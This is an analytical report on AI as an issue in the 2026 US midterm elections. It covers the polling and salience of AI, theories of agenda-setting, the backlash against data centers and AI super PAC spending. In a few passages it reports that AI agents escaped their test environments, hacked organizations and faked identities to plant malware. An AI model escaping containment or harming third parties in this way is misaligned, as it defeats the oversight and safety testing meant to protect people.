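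The Democrats' share was almost the same in the Times and Quinnipiac polls, but the Republicans' share was 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's. Some Republicans may have lost confidence in their party while Trump was playing down the danger. The pollsters may also have handled undecided voters differently, since 29% of Quinnipiac's respondents named neither party, compared with 18% in the Times poll. Of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, AI had the largest share of respondents who saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion. For immigration, that share was 9%.

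Neither party had much of a reputation on AI to defend. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters faulted both the administration and Congress. That gave challengers an issue to use against incumbents of either party. Quinnipiac also found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This shows which side voters take, but a candidate would still need to know how many of them would give up something else for the guardrails.

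### Who gains by raising the issue

Someone has to tell voters that the candidates differ, and the side losing a dispute often has the most reason to do so. E. E. Schattschneider made this argument in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) and in his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960). When two people fight in the street, the weaker one has good reason to appeal to the crowd, because the crowd can decide the fight by joining in. Similarly, the losing side in a private political dispute tries to involve the public, while the winning side tries to keep the public out.

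The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* calls these strategies the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues, and both appeared in the arguments of 2026. David Sacks, who had helped stop the May testing order with a phone call, argued in September that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow themselves down, which would leave the decision with them. House Speaker Mike Johnson proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major AI companies, which would have brought only a few more people into the decision. Sanders and others took their demands for a ban to the public.

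Schattschneider also pointed out that politicians have room for only a few big conflicts at once, so each new one pushes out an old one. A party that is winning the current argument won't want to change the subject. In the Times poll, Democrats led on every issue except AI, including the cost of living by 8 points. This gave Democratic candidates a reason to keep talking about prices, even as former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Republicans had more to gain from shifting the debate to AI, but President Trump had taken the less popular position on it. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, broke with him, saying that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

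Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries found a similar pattern among European parties in *Issue Entrepreneurship and Multiparty Competition* (2015). Parties that fared badly in the existing competition, for instance because they were shut out of government, were more likely to campaign on European integration. The big parties of left and right preferred to avoid the subject because it divided their supporters. In their book *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), de Vries and Hobolt add that a challenger benefits most from an issue that the established parties can't easily copy.

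By that standard, testing is a poor issue for an ambitious politician, because any rival can quickly erase the advantage by saying that he supports it too. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to copy. Hobolt and de Vries's work suggests that politicians who want to build their reputations on AI will choose bolder or more concrete proposals, and that testing will reach voters mainly as one item in a larger package. The American two-party system leaves little room for new parties, so these politicians are likely to be rebels inside the Democratic and Republican parties.

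### Sudden events and short-lived openings

Political scientists have also studied why Congress takes up a subject in one year after ignoring it for ten. John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transportation for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three things develop largely on their own:

- Problems come to officials' attention through accidents, statistics or complaints.
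- Specialists work out policies, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics changes through elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

Occasionally all three line up, and an advocate with a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the problem getting attention. Kingdon called this a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly.

The window for AI testing opened partway in September 2026. The escapes had supplied a problem, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had a mandatory testing bill that was already a year old. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. But the politics were unfavorable, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation.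 The White House instead reached the voluntary accord with six companies that month, a policy the president could accept. This fits Kingdon's account, in which officials who feel they must respond pick the proposal that current politics allows. His account also suggests that testing advocates should have a bill ready for 2027, when Democrats will control Congress, though Trump will still be able to veto it.

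Thomas Birkland looked more closely at accidents and disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls them focusing events if they are sudden and fairly rare, do visible harm, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 met all these conditions. Voters and senators saw pictures of oil-soaked birds at the same time, and in 1990 Congress passed an oil spill law after more than a decade of deadlock. Birkland compared oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes, and found that events do more to change the agenda when organized groups are ready to use them.

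The escapes of 2026 met only some of these conditions. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from tests. *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026) appeared a week later. On a single day in early August, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute disclosed more cases (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). In one of them, an agent had faked identities to plant malicious software. These events were sudden and new, and advocacy groups were ready to use them. But the public learned about them from the organizations running the tests, the known victims were a handful of organizations, and there was nothing to photograph. Birkland's work suggests that officials and specialists would react strongly to such events and voters less so.

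Even a strong public reaction tends to wear off. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs, who had developed the median-voter argument 15 years earlier, described how attention to a problem typically rises and falls. At first only experts worry about it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which demands a solution and believes one is within reach. People later learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They grow discouraged or bored, and another problem draws their attention. Interest settles at a low level, though usually a little above where it started.

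Downs thought the public was most likely to lose interest in a problem when most people don't suffer from it themselves and powerful groups benefit from its causes. Both are true of untested AI. But he also noticed that agencies and laws created at the height of public interest usually survive after people stop paying attention. Whether Congress passes a testing law while voters are alarmed therefore matters more than how long they stay alarmed.

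### Abortion before and after 2022

Abortion is a useful test of these ideas, because its salience rose and fell sharply while opinions about it hardly changed. For years before and after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, around six in ten Americans told pollsters that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Yet the share naming it in AP-NORC's surveys went from 2% in 2020 to 16% in December 2024 and back to 4% a year later. (The two later figures also include mentions of women's rights.)

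In 2020 the parties already disagreed about abortion, and most voters knew it. But *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that *Dobbs* overturned, prevented states from banning abortion early in pregnancy. A supporter of legal abortion could vote for a state legislator who wanted a ban, expecting that he could never pass one. In the model's terms, the candidates' positions were far apart, but they differed little in what they could do.

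*Dobbs* removed that protection in June 2022, and within months about a dozen states were enforcing near-total bans. The choice of legislator, governor or state judge now affected whether women in the state could get an abortion. In August, 59% of voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have let the legislature ban abortion. In the exit poll for that November's midterms, 27% of voters chose abortion from a short list as the issue that mattered most to their vote, close behind inflation at 31%. The ruling had such a large effect because it both made abortion matter more to voters and increased the practical difference between the candidates.

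The later fall is harder to explain. The bans were still in force in December 2025, so the problem hadn't been solved. Downs's account of fading attention could explain the fall. So could the election calendar, because AP-NORC ran its 2024 poll a month after a presidential campaign in which Kamala Harris had often talked about abortion. Mentions of foreign policy also fell over the same period, from 35% to 25%, and mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12%, while more people named their personal finances. But the share mentioning abortion fell by three-quarters, much more steeply than either.

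An AI disaster might not do for testing what *Dobbs* did for abortion rights, for two reasons. First, people were reacting to the loss of something they already had, while there is no federal testing law to take away. The nearest equivalent would be an act of Congress that canceled a state's AI protections, or the discovery that officials had called off a test that would have prevented an accident. Second, voters knew which party to punish for the abortion bans, while both parties would probably promise testing within days of an AI disaster. Voters could still blame whoever was in power for letting the disaster happen, in which case testing would enter the election as a question of competence.

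### Did the incidents of 2026 move AI up the list?

AI rose quickly in the rankings after the escapes. Navigator Research asks Americans to pick from a list the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much during the year. By October, about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but nearly three times as many, 61%, chose inflation and the cost of living.

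The timing fits the idea that the escapes drew people's attention, but other things happened in those weeks too. Employees of Anthropic warned publicly in September that AI could kill everyone, and the president called such fears a hoax. Data centers were a subject in many of the midterm campaigns then under way, and because Navigator asked about AI in general, a voter angry about a data center could also have picked AI. Half of the 10-point gain came after Navigator's September survey, which was itself more than a month after the first escapes. The escapes may have mattered partly because they made the September warnings easier to believe.

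A second question gives some evidence that safety was on people's minds. When Navigator asked respondents to choose their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose its effects on safety and security, compared with 35% for the economy and 35% for effects such as fake content and dependence on AI. But safety and security covered everything from phone scams to threats to humanity, and testing before release would help much more with some of these than others. Navigator didn't report the same breakdown for earlier months, so the result can't show that fear of escaped agents caused the rise.

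Over the same period, the share of people who named technology in response to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* question rose only from below 0.5% to 1%. The two results are compatible, because someone who moves AI from eighth place to fourth on her list will now choose it in Navigator's survey but still won't mention it to Gallup. The incidents seem to have moved AI into many people's top five, but close to first place for only a few. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

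A change of this size roughly corresponds to raising AI's weight in the model from 1 or 2 points to perhaps 5. That could matter in a close race, but only where voters saw a difference between the candidates. If Downs is right, much of the gain will disappear during 2027 unless further incidents or a fight in Congress sustain it.

### Would a fight over testing break the consensus?

The surest way for advocates to make voters care about testing AI before release is to have one party campaign on it against the other. But they have to accept the risk that Democratic and Republican voters will then start to disagree about testing.

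In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson describe how race came to divide the parties. Until the early 1960s, voters saw little difference between the parties on civil rights. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, championed the Civil Rights Act, and Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, voted against it. Politicians in each party gradually adopted these positions, and party activists followed. Ordinary voters noticed the difference and, over many years, changed either their views or their party loyalties. Carmines and Stimson stress that most issues never go through this process, because politicians don't stay divided for long enough or voters never notice.

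Climate change came to divide voters by party. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright show in *A Widening Gap* (2008) that in the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats believed that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats believed this, but only about four in ten Republicans did. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate that year, still proposed a limit on carbon emissions. The following summer, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill that would have imposed one. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters were partly reacting against the Democratic politicians they saw promoting climate policy in news reports.

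The split gave climate change a committed following among Democrats and very little among Republicans. In December 2025, AP-NORC found that 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans listed the environment among the problems they wanted the government to work on. The Democratic figure had fallen from 36% a year earlier, which shows that the attention an issue gains from a party fight can fade.

By September 2026, AI opinion showed some signs of the same process. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. In Verasight's June experiment, a proposal lost 11 points of Republican support when respondents read that Sanders was behind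 it, which suggests that attaching a politician's name to a proposal can quickly begin to divide people.

Yet voters in the two parties still wanted much the same thing. In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, published as *Trump and AI* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. They disagreed about Trump's AI policy, which 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure about it, although 77% approved of his performance in general. And 28% of Republicans thought that Trump put safety first, compared with 3% of Democrats. Some Republicans may have assumed that a president they like agrees with them. If he keeps attacking AI rules, that will become harder to believe, and they will have to choose between his view and their own.

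Carmines and Stimson's work suggests watching elected Republicans for signs of whether voters will split by party over testing. As long as Thune, Hawley and Rogers support some form of restraint, Republican voters can favor testing without feeling disloyal. The cost of testing also falls first on a few large companies, which voters in neither party are eager to protect. Limits on carbon, by contrast, threatened jobs in coal and oil regions, many of which voted Republican, and would have raised the price of gasoline. This difference makes a split like the one over climate less likely, though it wouldn't prevent one if Republican leaders united against testing.

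Such a split would probably hurt a testing law more than it hurt climate policy. Democrats eventually passed a major climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, by using a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. Republicans repealed much of the law in 2025, also on their own. The procedure excludes measures that affect the budget only incidentally, so it worked for clean energy subsidies but is unlikely to cover a requirement to test AI models. A testing law will therefore normally need some Republican votes. A Democratic candidate who campaigns on testing could win votes but make the law harder to pass, unless Republicans such as Hawley campaign on it too.

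## How data centers became an issue in the 2026 midterms

Opposition to data centers grew from scattered local disputes in 2025 into an issue in well over a hundred campaigns in 2026. In November, opponents won nearly every local vote on the subject. The opposition's effect on races for Congress and governor is much harder to establish, because Democrats gained almost everywhere that year. Testing AI before release was at least as popular with voters as opposing data centers, but few candidates campaigned on it.

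### How opposition grew

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers. Those that run AI use a lot of electricity, and many need water for cooling. For more than a decade governments mostly welcomed them, often with tax breaks, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). An early sign of trouble came in Georgia in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the state commission that regulates electricity prices after campaigning on rising bills and data centers.

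Two polls from early 2026 found different levels of opposition to new data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new data centers in their area, 21% in favor and 30% neutral. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed and 27% in favor. Gallup published its figure in May but did its interviews on March 2–18, while Annenberg's survey was still under way, so the 22-point gap is not evidence of a jump in opposition between March and May.

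Most of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while Gallup's four choices were all for or against. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. In March, then, about half of Americans opposed a local data center, and roughly another fifth would oppose one if they had to choose.

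Opposition then grew quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that by June and July, 61% were opposed and only 14% in favor. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while milder opposition hardly changed. The University of Virginia found 65% opposed in June, with a question much like Gallup's that also allowed "no opinion". Its researchers say that six months earlier, nearly half of the public would have accepted a local data center. That comparison relies on other polls, so differences in wording may explain some of the drop, but they can't explain the increase Annenberg found.

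Residents were by then protesting in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers. Most of the television ads came later. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reports that the ads had aired 15,000 times by early September, according to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. About 5,100 airings were in July and 7,100 in August, so fewer than 3,000 were before July. Much of the shift in opinion must have come before most of the ads, which suggests that candidates were responding to voters' views more than shaping them.

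The advertising then grew sharply. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by late September. A month later, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put the total cost of such ads at $173 million. Other totals differ because they count different things. *The AI Election* (2026), a review by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, estimates that Democratic ads about AI and holding technology companies to account cost $60 million. It found such ads in 136 races for federal office or governor. The most common ones linked the industry and its data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Warnings about AI's dangers were a lesser theme.

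### Why people object

People give different reasons for opposing data centers depending on whether a pollster offers them a list. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. In the October survey by TrueDot.ai that Lundry describes, higher electricity bills came first, well ahead of water use at 13%.

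Lundry's conclusion that the election was about affordability therefore fits TrueDot's results better than Gallup's. In Gallup's March survey, people who worried about the environment were far more likely to oppose a data center than people who didn't (78% against 52%). Worry about the price and supply of energy made much less difference (73% against 65%). Bills may have become more important between April and October, as candidates talked about them constantly. It is also possible that people think of water first but recognize bills as a reason when they see them on a list.

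Candidates had good reason to talk about electric bills. Lundry cites Consumer Reports research in which roughly 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up. In a University of Houston poll of Texas voters, 76% thought their own bills would go up if a data center opened nearby.

Jobs are the main argument for data centers, and 55% of supporters in Gallup's April survey mentioned them. But a finished data center employs few people for its size. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster, heard focus group participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the companies would use the buildings for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, connected such suspicions to an older distrust of technology companies, particularly social media platforms.

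Many people were also angry at their own officials. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organizer who said rural voters saw the same officials closing schools and "giving billions to data centers".

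The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost about $240 million in a typical county, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. These figures are probably too high, because people lose nothing by giving a high number in a survey. Still, they suggest that developers would struggle to win over a whole community with modest payments.

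### The local votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that favored limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down this count, which comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters passed 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans (some only on large sites) and three six-month pauses in Maine. They also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, seven of which were non-binding.

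Lundry, who built his own tracker, counts 47 measures on the same day, and opponents won 46 of them. At least three of his six extra measures are in Maine. Ballotpedia also reports that opponents won 46 of 47, but its count covers the whole year up to mid-November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota.

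The margins varied widely. These are Lundry's figures:

| Place | What the side limiting data centers wanted | Its share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | An advisory vote against data centers | 88% |
| Alhambra, California | To lock in the city's ban | 83%, with some ballots uncounted |
| Wilmington, Ohio | To overturn four rezonings | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | To reject a deal for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
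| Grove City, Ohio | A public vote on large developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Zoning rules, to gain a say over a planned site | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Independent review and a hearing before approval | About 25% |

Across Lundry's 47 measures, about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes favored limiting data centers, which is close to the support found in polls. In state referendums on gun background checks, by contrast, support fell 30 to 40 points short of national polls.

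However, most of the voting took place where opponents had already organized, so the places that voted were not a cross-section of the country. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that residents' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures then planned for the year. More than half of those measures were in Ohio, which *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls the center of the movement. No state has held a statewide vote on data centers. Campaigners for a statewide ban on the largest data centers in Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

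Republican and Democratic areas that restricted data centers voted much alike, as Persily observed. Morgan County and the county around Wilmington vote heavily Republican, and Alhambra votes heavily Democratic, but support for restrictions was around 80% or higher in all three places. Individual voters differed more by party. In the CBS exit poll, Lundry reports, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center. Republicans who have no strong view on data centers in general may well form one when a developer picks a site near their homes.

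### Did data centers help Democrats win?

Aronoff (2026) reports in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by November 6, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. They also gained more than 260 seats in state legislatures. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) writes that high prices, the war in Iran, and the usual midterm losses for the president's party also pointed to a Democratic victory. Almost any position that Democratic candidates shared would look like a winning one in such a year.

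Commentators most often cite races in places where data centers were already a source of local dispute. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three winners had hard-line positions on data centers.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a halt to new data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that one research group expects to cost the state $3.3 billion. But the candidates for governor differed less than their slogans suggested. Texas paused permits for large data centers while Abbott was still governor, and Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, noted that Abbott had grown more skeptical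 of them as the election approached.

In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governorship and Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points. Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Lundry cites an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it did not pass.

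In a bigger surprise, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, unseated South Carolina's Republican senator, whom her ads nicknamed "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the senator was among the largest recipients of AI industry money, and the ads portrayed her as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data center than about voters' living costs. Because the ads attacked her over Trump, prices and data centers at once, the result can't show which of these mattered.

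Exit polls don't settle the question either. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, as CBS News reports. But most Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. A made-up example shows how opponents could favor Democrats even if data centers changed nobody's vote:

- Democrats make up 35% of voters, Republicans 35% and independents 30%, and each group opposes data centers at the rate CBS found.
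- Whatever they think of data centers, 95% of the Democrats, 5% of the Republicans and 55% of the independents vote Democratic.

In this example, 57% of data center opponents vote Democratic, compared with 35% of everyone else. The whole gap exists because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, found a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. This poll has the same weakness, since voters can prefer a party's position on an issue and still vote for other reasons.

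Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favor), and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were "boosters". But Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. Republicans lost seats across the country that year, so most of the defeated incumbents were bound to come from the party that favored data centers.

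Newsweek also doesn't report how many boosters kept their seats. If 85% of the Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their views on AI made no difference. The Senate figure is even weaker evidence, because Newsweek gives it as 60% when only two of the five defeated Republican senators (40%) had booster scores. Newsweek apparently also counted the South Carolina senator because of her donors. A fair test would compare Republican boosters with Republican skeptics in districts that were equally hard to hold.

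However, Reason cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who put data centers at the front of their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by attacking them. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) supports part of that explanation, because it found both parties spending millions on such ads. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the message most in difficult races, perhaps in conservative areas where they needed Republican votes. They would then have done worse than other Democrats even if the ads helped.

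People who work on campaigns also disagreed. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns are unlikely to have chosen a message that failed, because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. The number of campaigns using the message is some evidence that it tested well, but campaigns also copy each other, and a message that tests well may add little once every voter has heard it repeatedly.

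Data centers may have decided a few close races, but none of this evidence shows that they did. There is clearer evidence that candidates believed the issue mattered. Husted, Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won another term, all adjusted their positions before voting began.

### Why data centers reached voters and testing did not

Wilmington shows how easily voters can connect a data center to the people responsible for it. In February, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land. Residents knew which land was affected and who had voted for the change, and they collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still went to the polls to overturn the council's decision. In some other places, disputes over data centers have led to recall elections for officials.

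This is the chain Arnold described, from an effect to a decision to a named politician. For AI testing, each link is missing or weak. People can't see an untested model the way they can see a data center, and the companies that decide whether to test it are not elected.

It also takes far fewer people to force a local vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a December 1 referendum on a plan for up to $50 billion in data center bonds. Supporters of AI testing have no similar option, because a town council can refuse to rezone a field but can't order OpenAI to test a model, and the United States has no national referendums. A testing requirement has to come from Congress or a state government, where the people who want it are a small share of any politician's constituents.

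Voters see their electricity bills every month. A voter may not know how much of an increase is due to a data center, and this may be hard to work out, but she knows her bill has gone up, and a candidate can offer her an explanation. *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) describes power bills as the issue that brought the AI industry into the governors' races. A testing law, by contrast, is meant to prevent something that most voters have never experienced, and a candidate would struggle to show them afterwards that it had worked.

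The parties were also easier to tell apart on data centers. Newsweek's scorecard covered five subjects, and the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on all of them, including safety and regulation, except data centers. Trump sharpened the contrast in August when he wrote that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should reject data centers, so even a Republican who had turned against them belonged to the party of their best-known defender. In the points calculation used earlier, voters could see a larger difference between the candidates on data centers than on testing, where they saw almost none.

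These explanations overlap, but a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, reported by Lundry, helps separate them. Voters were split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The technology and the companies were the same in all three questions, so nearness alone seems to account for much of the opposition.

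Lundry found that the side limiting data centers averaged 79% in ballot measures on a specific project and 78% in those on a complete ban. It averaged only 51% on five measures that didn't mention data centers but set rules for how a community should decide on large developments. Harwood's measure was the closest to pre-deployment testing, because it would have required an independent review before approval. About three-quarters of the town's 430 voters rejected it.

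Five small votes are weak evidence, and support may have been lower because the words "data center" were missing. The polls in earlier sections also support the opposite conclusion, since voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI. But a testing law is also a rule about process, so its supporters would probably do better campaigning on a particular danger that a test would catch than on the merits of independent review.

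### Does anger at data centers help testing?

Some people do oppose data centers because they worry about AI. In Gallup's April survey, most opponents who didn't mention resources, pollution, local life or costs had concerns about AI itself. A minority of TrueDot's respondents also named harms from AI. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters data centers with safety rules, fewer chose a ban.

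In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue that the public's concern gives Democrats an electoral reason to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda. But the reasons people gave for opposing data centers in the researchers' own August survey mostly had nothing to do with AI models: 28% mentioned the environment and 15% the quality of local life. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without mentioning AI testing, by protecting the water supply or making developers pay for the grid.

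Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence that opposition to local data centers doesn't make people more worried about AI in general or more likely to want it regulated. Over the four months between the surveys, opposition to local data centers rose, but demand for AI regulation barely changed. The share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. An effect could still take longer to appear, or show up only in questions about testing, which Annenberg didn't ask.

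How much people used AI also had little to do with their views on data centers. Heavy users were much less likely than nonusers to expect AI to harm the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

Opposition to data centers and support for testing AI before release are also strongest among different groups. Annenberg found opposition to data centers highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and lowest among those 65 and over, at 57%. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a formal review before release was lowest among younger voters and highest among the oldest. Democrats were 25 points more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data center in the CBS exit poll, but Democrats and Republicans supported a testing bill equally. A campaign for testing that assumed opponents of data centers already supported testing would contact many of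 the wrong people.

The backlash could still help testing indirectly. Dozens of newly elected Democrats attacked AI companies in their campaigns, and they may find it easier to vote for rules those companies dislike. Mamo, who advised some of the campaigns, was wary of reading a national mandate into the local votes, since some parts of the country want the investment. Legislators could also link the two issues directly by making safety tests a condition of permission to build data centers, though none of the 41 local measures did so.

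## Campaign spending for and against AI regulation in 2026

While residents organized against data centers, AI companies and investors funded campaigns of their own. AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and roughly three-quarters of it came from two networks that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Most of their ads didn't mention AI, so voters could rarely learn from them where a candidate stood on it. The most expensive race was a Manhattan primary, where a well-known advocate of AI rules lost to another Democrat who supported the same rules.

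### The two networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

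Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First a few months later to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has two arms, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes blocking state AI laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly by paying for research or lobbying that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

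The networks announced much larger sums than they spent on candidates. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), while Michigan Public reported in June that Leading the Future had raised just over $75 million. Some of the difference may be money held by nonprofits. One of them, Build American AI, had about $50 million in cash in August and was starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The $79 million also leaves out state races, where Meta and Google were funding super PACs too.

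Groups that wanted more AI regulation outspent opponents of strict rules in the primaries. In late June, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited a tally of nearly $28 million from groups such as Public First and $22 million from groups such as Leading the Future. But about $19 million of the pro-regulation money and $8 million of the opposing money went to the Manhattan race. Elsewhere, opponents of strict rules spent more, roughly $14 million to $9 million.

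### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, entered the race for an open House seat in the middle of Manhattan in October 2025. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state law that makes AI developers publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future made him its main target.

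Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Other totals differ because they count different groups and dates:

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Who is included on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sataua | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First |
| NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* | Not given | About $13 million | Public First |
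| City & State (2026) | About $8 million | About $18 million | Groups linked to Anthropic, and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen |

On any of these counts, AI money for Bores exceeded AI money against him by at least three to two, and probably by about two to one. Bores still finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote.

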